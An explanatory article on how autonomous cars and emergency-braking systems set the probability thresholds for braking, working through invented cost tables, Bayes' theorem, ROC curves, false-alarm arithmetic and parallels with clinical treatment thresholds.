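# How cautious should an autonomous system be? Choosing action thresholds when errors cost different amounts

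## Why can't a system simply be as careful as possible?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts on its own readings of its surroundings without a person approving each act, such as a driverless taxi or a car that brakes by itself. Sensors can't show for certain whether danger is present, so the software estimates the probability of danger. Designers must decide in advance how high that probability must be before the machine takes a protective action such as braking. This cut-off is called the action threshold. A machine with a high threshold will sometimes carry on into real danger, but a low threshold will make it react repeatedly to dangers that do not exist. Doctors face the same problem when they decide how suspicious a test result must be before they treat a patient.

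A car is moving at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk when its camera and radar detect a faint, low shape in the lane about forty metres ahead. It might be a dog, a plastic bag, or steam from a drain. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain of software that handles such input. Perception modules detect and classify the objects around the car, prediction modules estimate where each one will go, planning modules compute a path that avoids them, and a control system works the brakes and steering. If this software estimates a 5% probability that the shape is a real obstacle that the car will hit unless it brakes, a car with an action threshold of 2% brakes, while the same car with a threshold of 10% drives on.

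Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, and an engineer may find no explicit braking threshold inside it. These systems still brake for some faint shapes and not for others, so they have a threshold in effect, even if nobody chose it.

### Four outcomes

The shape is a hazard or it isn't, and the car brakes or it doesn't. That gives four outcomes.

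| Outcome | Hazard ahead? | Car brakes? | What it can cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct braking | Yes | Yes | A jolt, a delay, some risk of a collision from behind | Occupants, the driver behind |
| False alarm | No | Yes | The same jolt, delay and risk, with nothing gained | Occupants, the driver behind, other traffic |
| Miss | Yes | No | Damage, injury or death | Pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles, occupants |
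| Correct passing | No | No | Nothing beyond ordinary driving | Nobody in particular |

A false alarm is a protective action taken when there was no hazard, and a miss is a failure to take protective action when there was one. The usual terms in engineering papers are "false positive" and "false negative".

Telling a correct stop from a false alarm takes care, because a correct stop prevents the collision that would have shown it was needed. *Generalized Regressive Motion* (2015), a study of simulated agents that stop when another object appears to threaten a collision, classifies each stop by what would have happened if both parties had kept their velocities at that moment. The stop is correct if they would have collided and a false alarm if they would have passed each other. On a real road nobody can rerun the moment, so the label depends on a reconstruction of what would have happened.

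The harm from misses is easier to see. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, made automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on future cars. AEB brakes by itself, or adds force to the driver's braking, when it predicts a collision. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States in 2019 and injured 574,000. Another 6,272 pedestrians died in motor-vehicle crashes. The agency expects its rule to save at least 362 lives a year. It also notes that pedestrian braking protects people outside the car, which makes it hard to predict how quickly the market would have adopted the technology without the rule.

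False alarms leave less evidence, but the same regulator takes them seriously. It kept two tests for needless braking in the 2024 rule after considering whether design paperwork or stored crash data could replace them. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* was still inviting data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

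Most people would say that a miss is worse than a false alarm. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) builds in that assumption. It assigns each error its own penalty and suggests, as an illustration, that an unnoticed collision might be ten times as bad as a false alarm. Once someone has set the penalties, a short formula gives the threshold with the lowest expected penalty. Even if a miss were ten thousand times as bad, a false alarm would still carry some penalty.

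### Buying fewer misses with more false alarms

Better sensors can reduce both misses and false alarms. With the same sensors, lowering the threshold prevents some misses but adds some false alarms. Two emergency-braking systems described in November 2026 are near opposite ends of this tradeoff.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a braking rule from an entry to a driving-simulation contest. The developers replayed logged drives through the rule, some with front collisions and some clean. Their initial, cautious setting braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked falsely in 29 of 46 clean drives. The developers then tuned the rule.

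At the other end, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort brake against objects crossing the car's path. The brake fires only after several consecutive sensor scans agree. In 71,497 trials with no collision and no need to brake, it fired 799 times, a false-alarm rate of 1.12%. In the 34,663 trials where braking could have prevented a collision, it stayed off in 24.2%. Its designers accept these misses because the car's main driving system should deal with most crossings first. Without that system, missing about a quarter of avoidable collisions would be much harder to defend.

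### Two policies that need no sensors

A system can eliminate one kind of error by always taking the same action. A car that always brakes has no misses, because a miss is a failure to brake when needed, and one that never brakes has no false alarms, because a false alarm is braking when there is no need. Neither policy requires a camera, radar or detection software, so a buyer can't use a perfect score on one kind of error to judge whether the system works.

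The computer scientists Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, turn this into a standard. They call such policies trivial classifiers, and they judge a real classifier by how much it lowers the expected cost below the cost of the better trivial one. Expected cost here means the average cost over many situations, and it depends on the base rate, which is how often a hazard is really present among the situations the system judges. Write p for the base rate, m for the share of hazards the system misses, and f for the share of harmless situations in which it brakes. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the right action in the same situation. Then, per situation:

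- the system costs p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F;
- never braking costs p × M;
- always braking costs (1 − p) × F.

A system is useless if its expected cost is no lower than that of the best policy that ignores its sensors. That policy is either to always brake or to never brake, because braking at random, say for every third object, has an expected cost between those two.

The simulation entry's first setting shows how demanding this is. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs ten, the illustrative ratio from 2017, and a collision without at least a second's warning counts as a miss, the setting costs 3 × 10 + 29 = 59 units over the 87 drives. Never braking costs 410 units and always braking costs 46, so the setting does worse than always braking even though it caught 38 of 41 collisions. It would beat both trivial policies if a miss cost, say, five times as much as a false alarm.

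The sample also has a high proportion of drives that lead towards a collision, as a sample for tuning brakes must. If only one drive in a thousand did, and the two error rates stayed the same, the setting would cost about 630 units per thousand drives, compared with 10 for never braking. It would again be useless, this time because never braking, rather than always braking, is the better policy.

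A system can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. Drummond and Holte give the example of detecting wheel failures on trains, where a missed failure can lead to a major accident. With stakes this high, a detector will inevitably raise many false alarms. Users may dislike them at first, but the detector can still lower the total cost. Usefulness is also a matter of degree. If the better trivial policy is wrong 1% of the time, a classifier is wrong 0.4% of the time, and both kinds of error are equally costly, the classifier removes 60% of the cost.

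### The parked car

The arithmetic above understates the loss from constant braking, because it counts one unit for a drive with one needless slowdown and the same for a drive in which the car never moves. A car that always brakes is effectively parked, and its owner loses every journey it would have made. Parking the car is still a policy that ignores its sensors, so it belongs in the comparison. If a driving system's crashes, jolts and delays together outweigh the value of the journeys, its owner would do better to leave it parked.

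Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry, for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They asked what such a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. A researcher in the Netherlands who works on ethics and human-AI interaction said that safety is essential, but that giving priority to zero risk could mean no movement at all. A consultant in the United States warned about unnecessary stops and excessive yielding, which disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers.

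The same consultant called safety non-negotiable, and it's hard to hold both views literally. If no amount of mobility could justify any added risk, the car would never leave the kerb. "Non-negotiable" must mean something weaker, perhaps a minimum standard or a very high weight on avoiding harm. We can't tell from the study how many specialists would agree, because the interviewers recruited through their own networks and referrals, and the zero-risk remark came from one person. But the remark is an argument, and whether it's sound doesn't depend on how many specialists share it.

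Even a parked car is harmless only if it is parked in a safe place. A moving car that cannot safely continue has to stop where it is or find somewhere better. The industry calls the stable state it should reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means slowing, pulling over or stopping, with hazard lights on. Tandon and colleagues point out that this approach assumes less motion means less risk, provided that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. That is reasonable for a car with a failing sensor on a quiet street, but in a live lane other drivers have to swerve, and robotaxis have stopped in the path of emergency crews. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that current safety terminology is poorly suited to such cases, because a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can raise the risk to people nowhere near it. Waiting has a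 similar problem on a smaller scale. Suryana and colleagues give the example of staying behind another vehicle, which poses little risk at first but more as the hesitation continues and the traffic changes.

Caution can seem to have no downside when a scoring rule ignores the harm it does. In the simulation contest, a car that is hit from behind does not lose its whole score for the scene. A car also earns nothing more for progress after covering 80% of the reference distance, although real passengers want to travel the whole route. The developers acknowledge that this scoring rewards conservative braking.

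### Driver assistance and automated driving

The evidence on thresholds comes from two kinds of system, driver support and automated driving, and an error means something different in each. According to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), you are driving when driver support features are switched on, even with your feet off the pedals, but not when automated driving features are switched on. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and driver support covers Levels 0 to 2. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists automatic emergency braking (AEB) as driver support, among features that give only warnings and momentary assistance. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, is also driver support.

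At Level 3 and above, the software is an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. That task includes avoiding crashes, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), avoiding crashes is the driver's job and the software is a backup.

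The effect of a trivial policy, such as never braking, depends on whether the car has a human driver. If an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system never brakes, the driver will usually brake in time. The system's misses do harm only when the driver also fails, while its false alarms interrupt a driver who may be doing everything right. Both facts favour a high threshold for braking. A robotaxi has no driver to brake when it fails to, or to press the accelerator after a needless stop, so its false alarms can also last longer.

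Carmakers set the thresholds for automatic emergency braking high. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes the systems of its day as tuned for an extremely small rate of false alarms, even though this meant more misses, because hard braking at the last second is frightening and invites a collision from behind. The systems worked only at low speeds, where a false alarm does less damage. The paper proposed braking earlier and more gently, which would make each false alarm less harmful, so designers could tolerate more of them.

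The 2024 US rule requires much more, including that AEB activate at speeds up to 90 mph. In preliminary tests, model-year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Basic AEB has spread without the rule. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to put AEB on nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

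## What threshold gives the lowest expected cost?

An emergency brake with a high threshold and a robotaxi with a low one can both be right, because their errors cost different amounts. Bayesian decision theory, a formal account of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to derive a threshold from those amounts. The decision-maker estimates the probability of a hazard from the evidence and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it can be best to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, and a car may be right to brake for a shape that is most likely a plastic bag.

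Take the faint shape in the lane at dusk and give each outcome a cost. These numbers are invented.

| | Hazard ahead | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 10 (correct braking) | 2 (false alarm) |
| Car drives on | 1,000 (miss) | 0 (correct passing) |

Correct braking costs more than a false alarm because a car that brakes for a real obstacle has to stop and may still touch it, while a car that brakes for steam can release the brakes after a moment.

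Let p now be the probability that this particular shape is a hazard, not the base rate. Then:

- expected cost of braking = p × correct braking + (1 − p) × false alarm
- expected cost of driving on = p × miss + (1 − p) × correct passing

At p = 5%, the expected cost of braking is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4 units and the expected cost of driving on is 50, so the car should brake.

The best threshold is the value of p at which the two expected costs are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives:

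(1 − p) × (false alarm − correct passing) = p × (miss − correct braking)

The left side is the expected waste from braking, and the right side is the expected saving. Solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

p* = (false alarm − correct passing) / [(false alarm − correct passing) + (miss − correct braking)]

With the invented costs, p* = 2 / (2 + 990), or about 0.2%, so the car should brake if there is more than about one chance in 500 that the shape is a hazard. Braking in one real emergency saves as much as 495 false alarms cost.

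By the same formula, any threshold implies a cost ratio, even if the engineers who chose it never wrote down any costs. A car that brakes at 2% treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and one that brakes at 10% treats it as nine times as bad.

### Which cost tables make sense?

Elkan requires a cost table in which braking for nothing costs more than driving past a harmless shape, and missing a real hazard costs more than braking for it. If braking for nothing had no extra cost while misses still did harm, the best policy would be to always brake. If braking did nothing to reduce the harm from real hazards, the best policy would be to never brake. If a table breaks both conditions, a case Elkan leaves to the reader, the rule reverses and the car should brake only when a hazard is unlikely.

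A car that detects an obstacle very late can come close to breaking the requirement about misses. Suppose the shape is so near that braking saves only 100 of the 1,000 units. The threshold is then 2 / (2 + 100), or about 2%, which is about ten times the earlier threshold because braking prevents much less of the loss.

Elkan shows that multiplying every cost in the table by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, does not change the decisions. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the stronger result that the decisions stay the same even when the amount is added only to the two costs for one true state. For example, if a real obstacle adds 500 units of passenger distress whether or not the car brakes, a miss costs 1,500 and correct braking costs 510. The difference is still 990, so the threshold does not change.

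Designers can therefore subtract the cost of the right action from each column and work with the two numbers that remain, here 990 and 2. Only their ratio affects the threshold. *PRISM* (2026) applies this simplified rule to an AI agent that decides whether to offer unrequested help. The two costs are those of an unwanted offer and a missed chance to help, and correct decisions cost nothing.

The simplification preserves the right decisions but can give the wrong totals. Elkan criticises a cost table that came with a well-known set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a bank has the same amount of money after rejecting either kind of applicant, so both rejections should cost the same. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer for each of the four outcomes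 with a bank that has four customers who borrow and repay. The true difference between them is 8 units, but the table gives 6. By Ling and Sheng's result, the table still leads to the right decisions, because the differences within each column are correct.

Counting the same loss twice changes decisions. If a designer assigns a loss of 2 units to a false alarm for lost time and also a gain of 2 units to correct passing for time saved, the difference between the two outcomes doubles to 4 units, and the threshold roughly doubles to 0.4%.

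### A car close behind

Now suppose another car is following closely. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how delays can add up after a sudden stop when people are driving the cars behind. Each driver reacts a little later than the one ahead, so cars further back may collide even if the first follower stops in time.

If the close follower in the invented example raises the cost of a false alarm from 2 to 40, the threshold becomes 40 / (40 + 990), or about 3.9%. The follower would also raise the cost of correct braking, but adding the same 38 units there moves the threshold only to 4.0%.

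The car should still brake for a shape with a 5% probability of being a hazard, though only just, because braking has an expected cost of 38.5 and driving on has an expected cost of 50. For a shape at 1%, the best action depends on the traffic. With nobody behind, braking costs about 2 units on average and driving on costs 10, so the car should brake. With a car close behind, braking costs about 40 and driving on costs 10, so it should drive on. No single threshold is right in both situations, so the software has to work out the costs for the situation it is in.

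The same detector can be used in situations with different costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that if the detector's probabilities are calibrated, its users know how to move the threshold as the costs change. Calibrated means, for example, that about 5% of the cases given a 5% probability turn out to be hazards.

Banks have the same reason to avoid a fixed threshold. In Elkan's illustration, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent card payment it approves and earns 2% of a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys the customer. By the formula, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

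Some braking systems lack the information to do this. The last-resort brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* receives the car's planned path and scans from one front-mounted laser sensor. It scores whether an object occupies the strip of road the car's body will sweep through, and how urgent braking has become. Strong evidence on either score can trigger a stop. Neither input shows whether anyone is behind, so a following car cannot affect the decision.

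Such a system can do no better than use the average cost of a false alarm. If a car were close behind one time in five, whether or not the hazard was real, that average would be 9.6 units and the best single threshold would be about 1%. This is too high when the road is empty and too low when a car is close behind.

### Ease off, brake gently or brake hard

A car can do more than brake fully or not at all. A graph of expected cost against p shows how several responses compare. Each response is a straight line that runs from its cost when there is no hazard (p = 0) to its cost when the hazard is real (p = 1). Perello Nieto, in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, draws such lines for a classifier's predictions and for a third option, making no prediction. At any value of p, the best option is the one with the lowest line, and the thresholds are the values of p where a different line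 becomes the lowest.

The table adds two milder responses to the running example, again with invented costs. "Clear" means nobody is behind, and "followed" means a car is close behind.

| Response | Cost if hazard | Cost if no hazard, clear | Best range of p, clear | Cost if no hazard, followed | Best range of p, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | below 0.025% | 0 | below 0.25% |
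| Ease off | 600 | 0.1 | 0.025% to 0.08% | 1 | 0.25% to 0.8% |
| Brake gently | 100 | 0.5 | 0.08% to 1.6% | 5 | 0.8% to 28% |
| Brake hard | 10 | 2 | above 1.6% | 40 | above 28% |

Each boundary between two neighbouring responses comes from the formula for p*, with the milder response replacing driving on. When nobody is behind, braking hard instead of gently wastes an extra 1.5 units if the shape is harmless and saves 90 if it is not, so the boundary is 1.5 / (1.5 + 90), or about 1.6%.

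With milder responses available, the car on the clear road starts to react at 0.025% instead of 0.2%, but brakes hard only above 1.6%. With a car behind, the best response to the 5% shape is gentle braking, at an expected cost of 9.8 units. If the car could only brake hard or drive on, the lowest expected cost would be 38.5 units.

Extra options don't always help. Suppose gentle braking on the clear road cost 1.5 units for a harmless shape and 400 for a real one. It would be better than easing off when p is high and better than hard braking when p is low, but it would never beat both at the same value of p. The designer could remove it without raising the expected cost.

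*Use of a low-cost forward-looking sonar for collision avoidance in small AUVs* (2023) applies the same method to small underwater robots. The software compares several avoidance manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. Each manoeuvre's loss includes the extra cost of its path compared with staying on course, and a collision adds the same loss whichever manoeuvre led to it.

Even in a real emergency, braking as hard as possible is not always the safest response. *How to Brake?* (2025) considers three vehicles in a line when the first one makes an emergency stop. If the other two both brake as hard as they can, this may cause a collision that a subtler plan would avoid. The study therefore trains the middle vehicle to choose how hard to brake while the last one brakes at its maximum.

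A system that can vary its response continuously doesn't need a threshold, because it can respond more strongly as a hazard becomes more likely. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) scores braking with a penalty equal to the square of any shortfall plus 0.12 times the square of any excess. It also adds a small penalty for changing the command and another for a very large shortfall. Suppose an object has probability p of being a real hazard that requires a deceleration of R, and otherwise requires no braking. Without the two added penalties, the expected penalty for braking at a is p(R − a)² + 0.12(1 − p)a², which is lowest when a = pR / [p + 0.12(1 − p)]. The best braking is about 30% of R at p = 5% and about 89% at p = 50%.

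### The same formula in medicine

Doctors have had this rule since 1975, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the braking formula, with B in place of what braking saves and H in place of what it wastes. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

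In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) trace part of this idea to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts by weighing the gain from correct predictions against the loss from false ones.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result. In *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (2009), Kohn finds both thresholds by drawing the expected-cost lines for the three strategies and marking where they cross.

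In another invented example, leaving a sick patient untreated costs 9 units, treating a healthy one costs 1, and a test costs 0.05. The test detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. By Kohn's formulas, the doctor should test when the probability of disease is between about 3% and 44%. Outside that range, the test costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. Böttcher and Felder note that the range narrows as a test becomes more expensive or more harmful. For a driverless car, the nearest equivalents to a test are slowing down for another look and asking a person for help.

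The 1980 model treats a test's accuracy as fixed. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests return a number instead of a yes or no, and that the best cut-off for that number depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A doctor who ignores this will test too little. The same objection applies to a car's detector, which usually returns a score.

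Few doctors use the formula in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically looked implausible next to the ones doctors apply. An earlier paper, *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014), surveyed 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, about invented patients with a possible lung clot or a possible relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, which suggests that doctors follow the formula's general direction. But a model that mixed calculation with intuition and regret matched their choices better than one based on expected cost alone, even though the survey's instructions stated the calculated threshold. These results don't show whether patients would do better if doctors followed the formula.

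### If a miss costs infinitely much

Some people would object to the figure of 1,000 in the braking example because they think no number of jolts and delays can add up to a death. On that view, no finite cost for a miss is high enough, and the threshold approaches zero as the cost grows without limit. With nobody behind and the other costs unchanged, a miss at 100,000 units gives a threshold of 0.002%, and a miss at 10 million gives 0.00002%.

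If the cost is infinite, driving on has an infinite expected cost whenever p is above zero. No sensor can bring p to exactly zero, so the car must always brake and stays parked. If hard braking also has any chance of killing someone in the car behind, both actions have an infinite expected cost and the formula cannot be used to choose between them.

Giving false alarms a cost of zero also makes the threshold zero, because the numerator is then zero. For this reason, *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* requires the harm of treatment to be above zero, noting that every treatment does some harm. Every needless stop by an autonomous system also does some harm, so the cost of a false alarm should be above zero too.

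Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi make clear in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, their commentary on Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 paper, that the Pauker and Kassirer model also needs finite costs. They add that continuity, one of the axioms behind expected-cost reasoning, is controversial. Continuity means roughly that a small enough chance of the worst outcome can be worth taking for the sake of something better. Anyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian for the sake of dinner, even if they reject the axiom in principle. A very large finite cost fits that behaviour and still produces a threshold that a car can use.

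### Probabilities, units and attitudes to risk

The formula also assumes that the car's estimate of p is exact. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* shows that if the estimate is never off by more than some margin, the extra expected cost is at most that margin times the sum of the two penalties. With penalties of 990 and 2, a margin of one percentage point could add up to 9.9 units per decision, about five times the penalty for a false alarm. This limit rises with the penalty for a miss, so designers who penalize misses more heavily need more accurate probabilities.

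Probability estimates need to be accurate mainly near the threshold. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues more generally that calibration is essential where two actions have equal expected costs. If the true probability for the 5% shape is 3%, the error makes no difference on the clear road, where the threshold is 0.2%. With another car behind, the threshold is 3.9%, and the error makes the system brake when it should drive on.

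Very unequal costs push the threshold to an extreme where probabilities may be least reliable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that either act automatically or pass an item to a human reviewer. When a wrong action cost 100 times as much as a review, one model using the formula's threshold had an average cost of 0.83 per item. After a standard correction that adjusts all the model's probabilities with a single setting, the cost rose to 1.01. The costs in the braking example are even more unequal, at 495 to 1. If nobody can estimate p at all, the formula gives no answer, and caution needs some other justification.

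Probabilities and costs must also be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how doctors can break this condition when they define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The risk of the event then enters the calculation twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. A car designer can make the same mistake. Suppose p is the probability that the car will hit something unless it brakes, so it already accounts for dogs that jump clear. If the designer also halves the cost of a miss because half of all dogs jump clear, the calculation counts their escape twice and the threshold roughly doubles.

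All the costs must be in the same unit, so someone has to decide how many jolts are as bad as a broken leg. This is hard to judge, and the people who decide are seldom the ones who get hurt.

The formula is also risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units counts the same as a certain loss of 10. That is reasonable for a company whose cars make millions of these decisions, since its average loss will be close to the expected loss, but it may not satisfy a pedestrian, who bears the whole loss or none of it. A designer can give the worst outcomes extra weight by adjusting the costs. For example, squaring every cost in the first table lowers the threshold from 0.2% to 0.0004%.

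## Why do rare hazards produce mostly false alarms, and does waiting for better evidence help?

The threshold formula starts from p, the probability that the shape in the lane is a hazard. This probability depends on both the detector's reading and how common hazards are, so the same reading gives a lower p where hazards are rarer.

Suppose a fleet of cars meets a million ambiguous shapes like the one at dusk, and one in 10,000 is a real obstacle. The cars' detector flags 99% of real obstacles and 1% of harmless shapes. (All these figures are invented.) It therefore flags 99 of the 100 real obstacles and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless shapes. That is about 101 false alarms for each true one, so the probability that a flagged shape is real is 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

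Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds of a hazard after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the reading occurs with a real obstacle than with a harmless shape, here 99% / 1% = 99. The odds of a real obstacle were 1 to 9,999 before the reading. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, after it.

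The term "false-alarm rate" usually means the share of harmless shapes that the detector flags, which is 1% here. It is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which is 99%. If a developer tests the same detector on a track where half the shapes are real obstacles, 99% of its alarms will be true. On the road, catching every real obstacle would barely change the share of alarms that are false. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about a hundredth of its present level.

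Whether the car should brake for a flagged shape depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A probability of 1% lies between the running example's two action thresholds, 0.2% on an empty road and 3.9% with a car close behind. On the empty road the car should therefore brake, even though it will nearly always be braking for a false alarm. A high proportion of false alarms doesn't prove that a threshold is too low.

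### Moving the cut-off and improving the detector

Most detectors return a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the detector flags a shape. Signal detection theory describes what happens as that cut-off moves. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) presents it as a way to separate how well the evidence distinguishes the two states of the world from how readily the decision-maker says yes, both of which determine accuracy.

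Harmless shapes and real obstacles each produce a range of scores. Real obstacles score higher on average, but the two ranges overlap, so lowering the cut-off catches more real obstacles and also flags more harmless shapes. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the cut-off only moves the system along this curve.

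A better detector separates the two spreads more and has a higher curve. Suppose both spreads are bell curves of the same width and the cut-off is halfway between their peaks. If the peaks are two standard deviations apart, the detector misses 16% of real obstacles and flags 16% of harmless shapes. At three standard deviations, both error rates fall to about 7%.

Wixted shows that two people with equally good memories can get different accuracy scores because one is readier to answer "old". In his example, they take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old, for an overall score of 84%. The other recognises 98% but wrongly calls 50% of the new ones old, for a score of 74%. Yet for both people, the results fit a gap of about two standard deviations between the average memory signals for old and new faces.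 Comparing two braking systems by accuracy alone can mislead in the same way if one brakes more readily.

The costs and the base rate together determine the best point on the curve. The car should brake when the likelihood ratio of the score is above

(extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss) × (odds against a hazard before the reading)

On the empty road this is (2 / 990) × 9,999, or about 20. With a car close behind it is (40 / 990) × 9,999, or about 404. The slope of the ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the score there, so the best cut-off is where the slope matches the number for that situation.

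A car can therefore have a very low action threshold and still need strong evidence to brake. It brakes when the probability of a real obstacle reaches 0.2%, but a typical ambiguous shape starts at 0.01%, so the score must be about 20 times as likely with a real obstacle as with a harmless shape.

The next table applies this to the invented detector, again assuming two bell curves of the same width. A hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% put the curves' peaks about 4.65 standard deviations apart. The table's figures are per million ambiguous shapes.

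| Cut-off | Real obstacles caught, of 100 | False alarms | Total cost, empty road | Total cost, car close behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 9,999 | 22,000 | 402,000 |
| Best for the empty road | 95 | 1,480 | 8,600 | 65,000 |
| Best with a car behind | 85 | 150 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| Never brake | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With a car close behind, the original cut-off results in four times as much harm as never braking. A stricter cut-off on the same sensor scores results in about a fifth as much harm as never braking, so the sensor isn't the problem. The original cut-off does badly because it treats barely suspicious shapes the same as very suspicious ones.

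On the empty road, the best cut-off misses about five real obstacles in a hundred instead of one, but it avoids 8,500 false alarms. If that trade is unacceptable, raising the cost of a miss above 1,000 units will move the cut-off toward fewer misses.

### Warnings that are usually false

In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this arithmetic to devices that warn drivers of impending collisions. They showed analytically that even a device with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can give mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. They also noted that experience with other technologies confirms that people dislike false warnings. The argument also applies to newer sensors. A better sensor makes a larger share of warnings true, but the improvement has to be enormous to offset a base rate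 of one in many thousands.

False alarms from a warning system can also cause misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes a cry-wolf effect, in which people who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore the system's advice. It cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an automated alarm may do better than the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. A warning prevents a collision only if the driver reacts, so a designer who lowers the cut-off to prevent misses may end up with more of them.

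Some needless warnings do less damage than others. Lees and Lee's *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* distinguishes false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to something the driver can see but doesn't consider dangerous. In a driving simulator, people who had experienced unnecessary alarms trusted the system more than people who had experienced false alarms, and braked more when a real collision threatened.

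Distrust also has an advantage, because a driver who doesn't rely on the system keeps watching the road. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, cite an experiment by Bliss and Acton in which drivers whose alarms were false half the time crashed less than drivers whose alarms were false a quarter of the time or never.

Nadler and colleagues also give an invented example of a pedestrian warning for bus drivers, in which a bus meets 10 real threats and 100 harmless situations in 100 miles. A strict setting misses two threats and gives two false alarms, at an expected cost of $456,000. A middle setting misses one and gives three, at $278,000. A lenient setting misses about 0.1 on average and gives 20, at $439,800. The lenient setting costs more than the middle one because each false alarm in the example has a 1% chance of leading to a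 collision with a pedestrian.

Ten threats in 100 miles is a very high base rate. With one threat instead of ten and the same error rates, the strict and middle settings each cost about $82,000. With even fewer threats, the strict setting is cheapest. The example also keeps the chance of a collision after a miss or a false alarm constant across settings. Nadler and colleagues expect that chance to vary, because drivers adapt to the mix of alarms they get.

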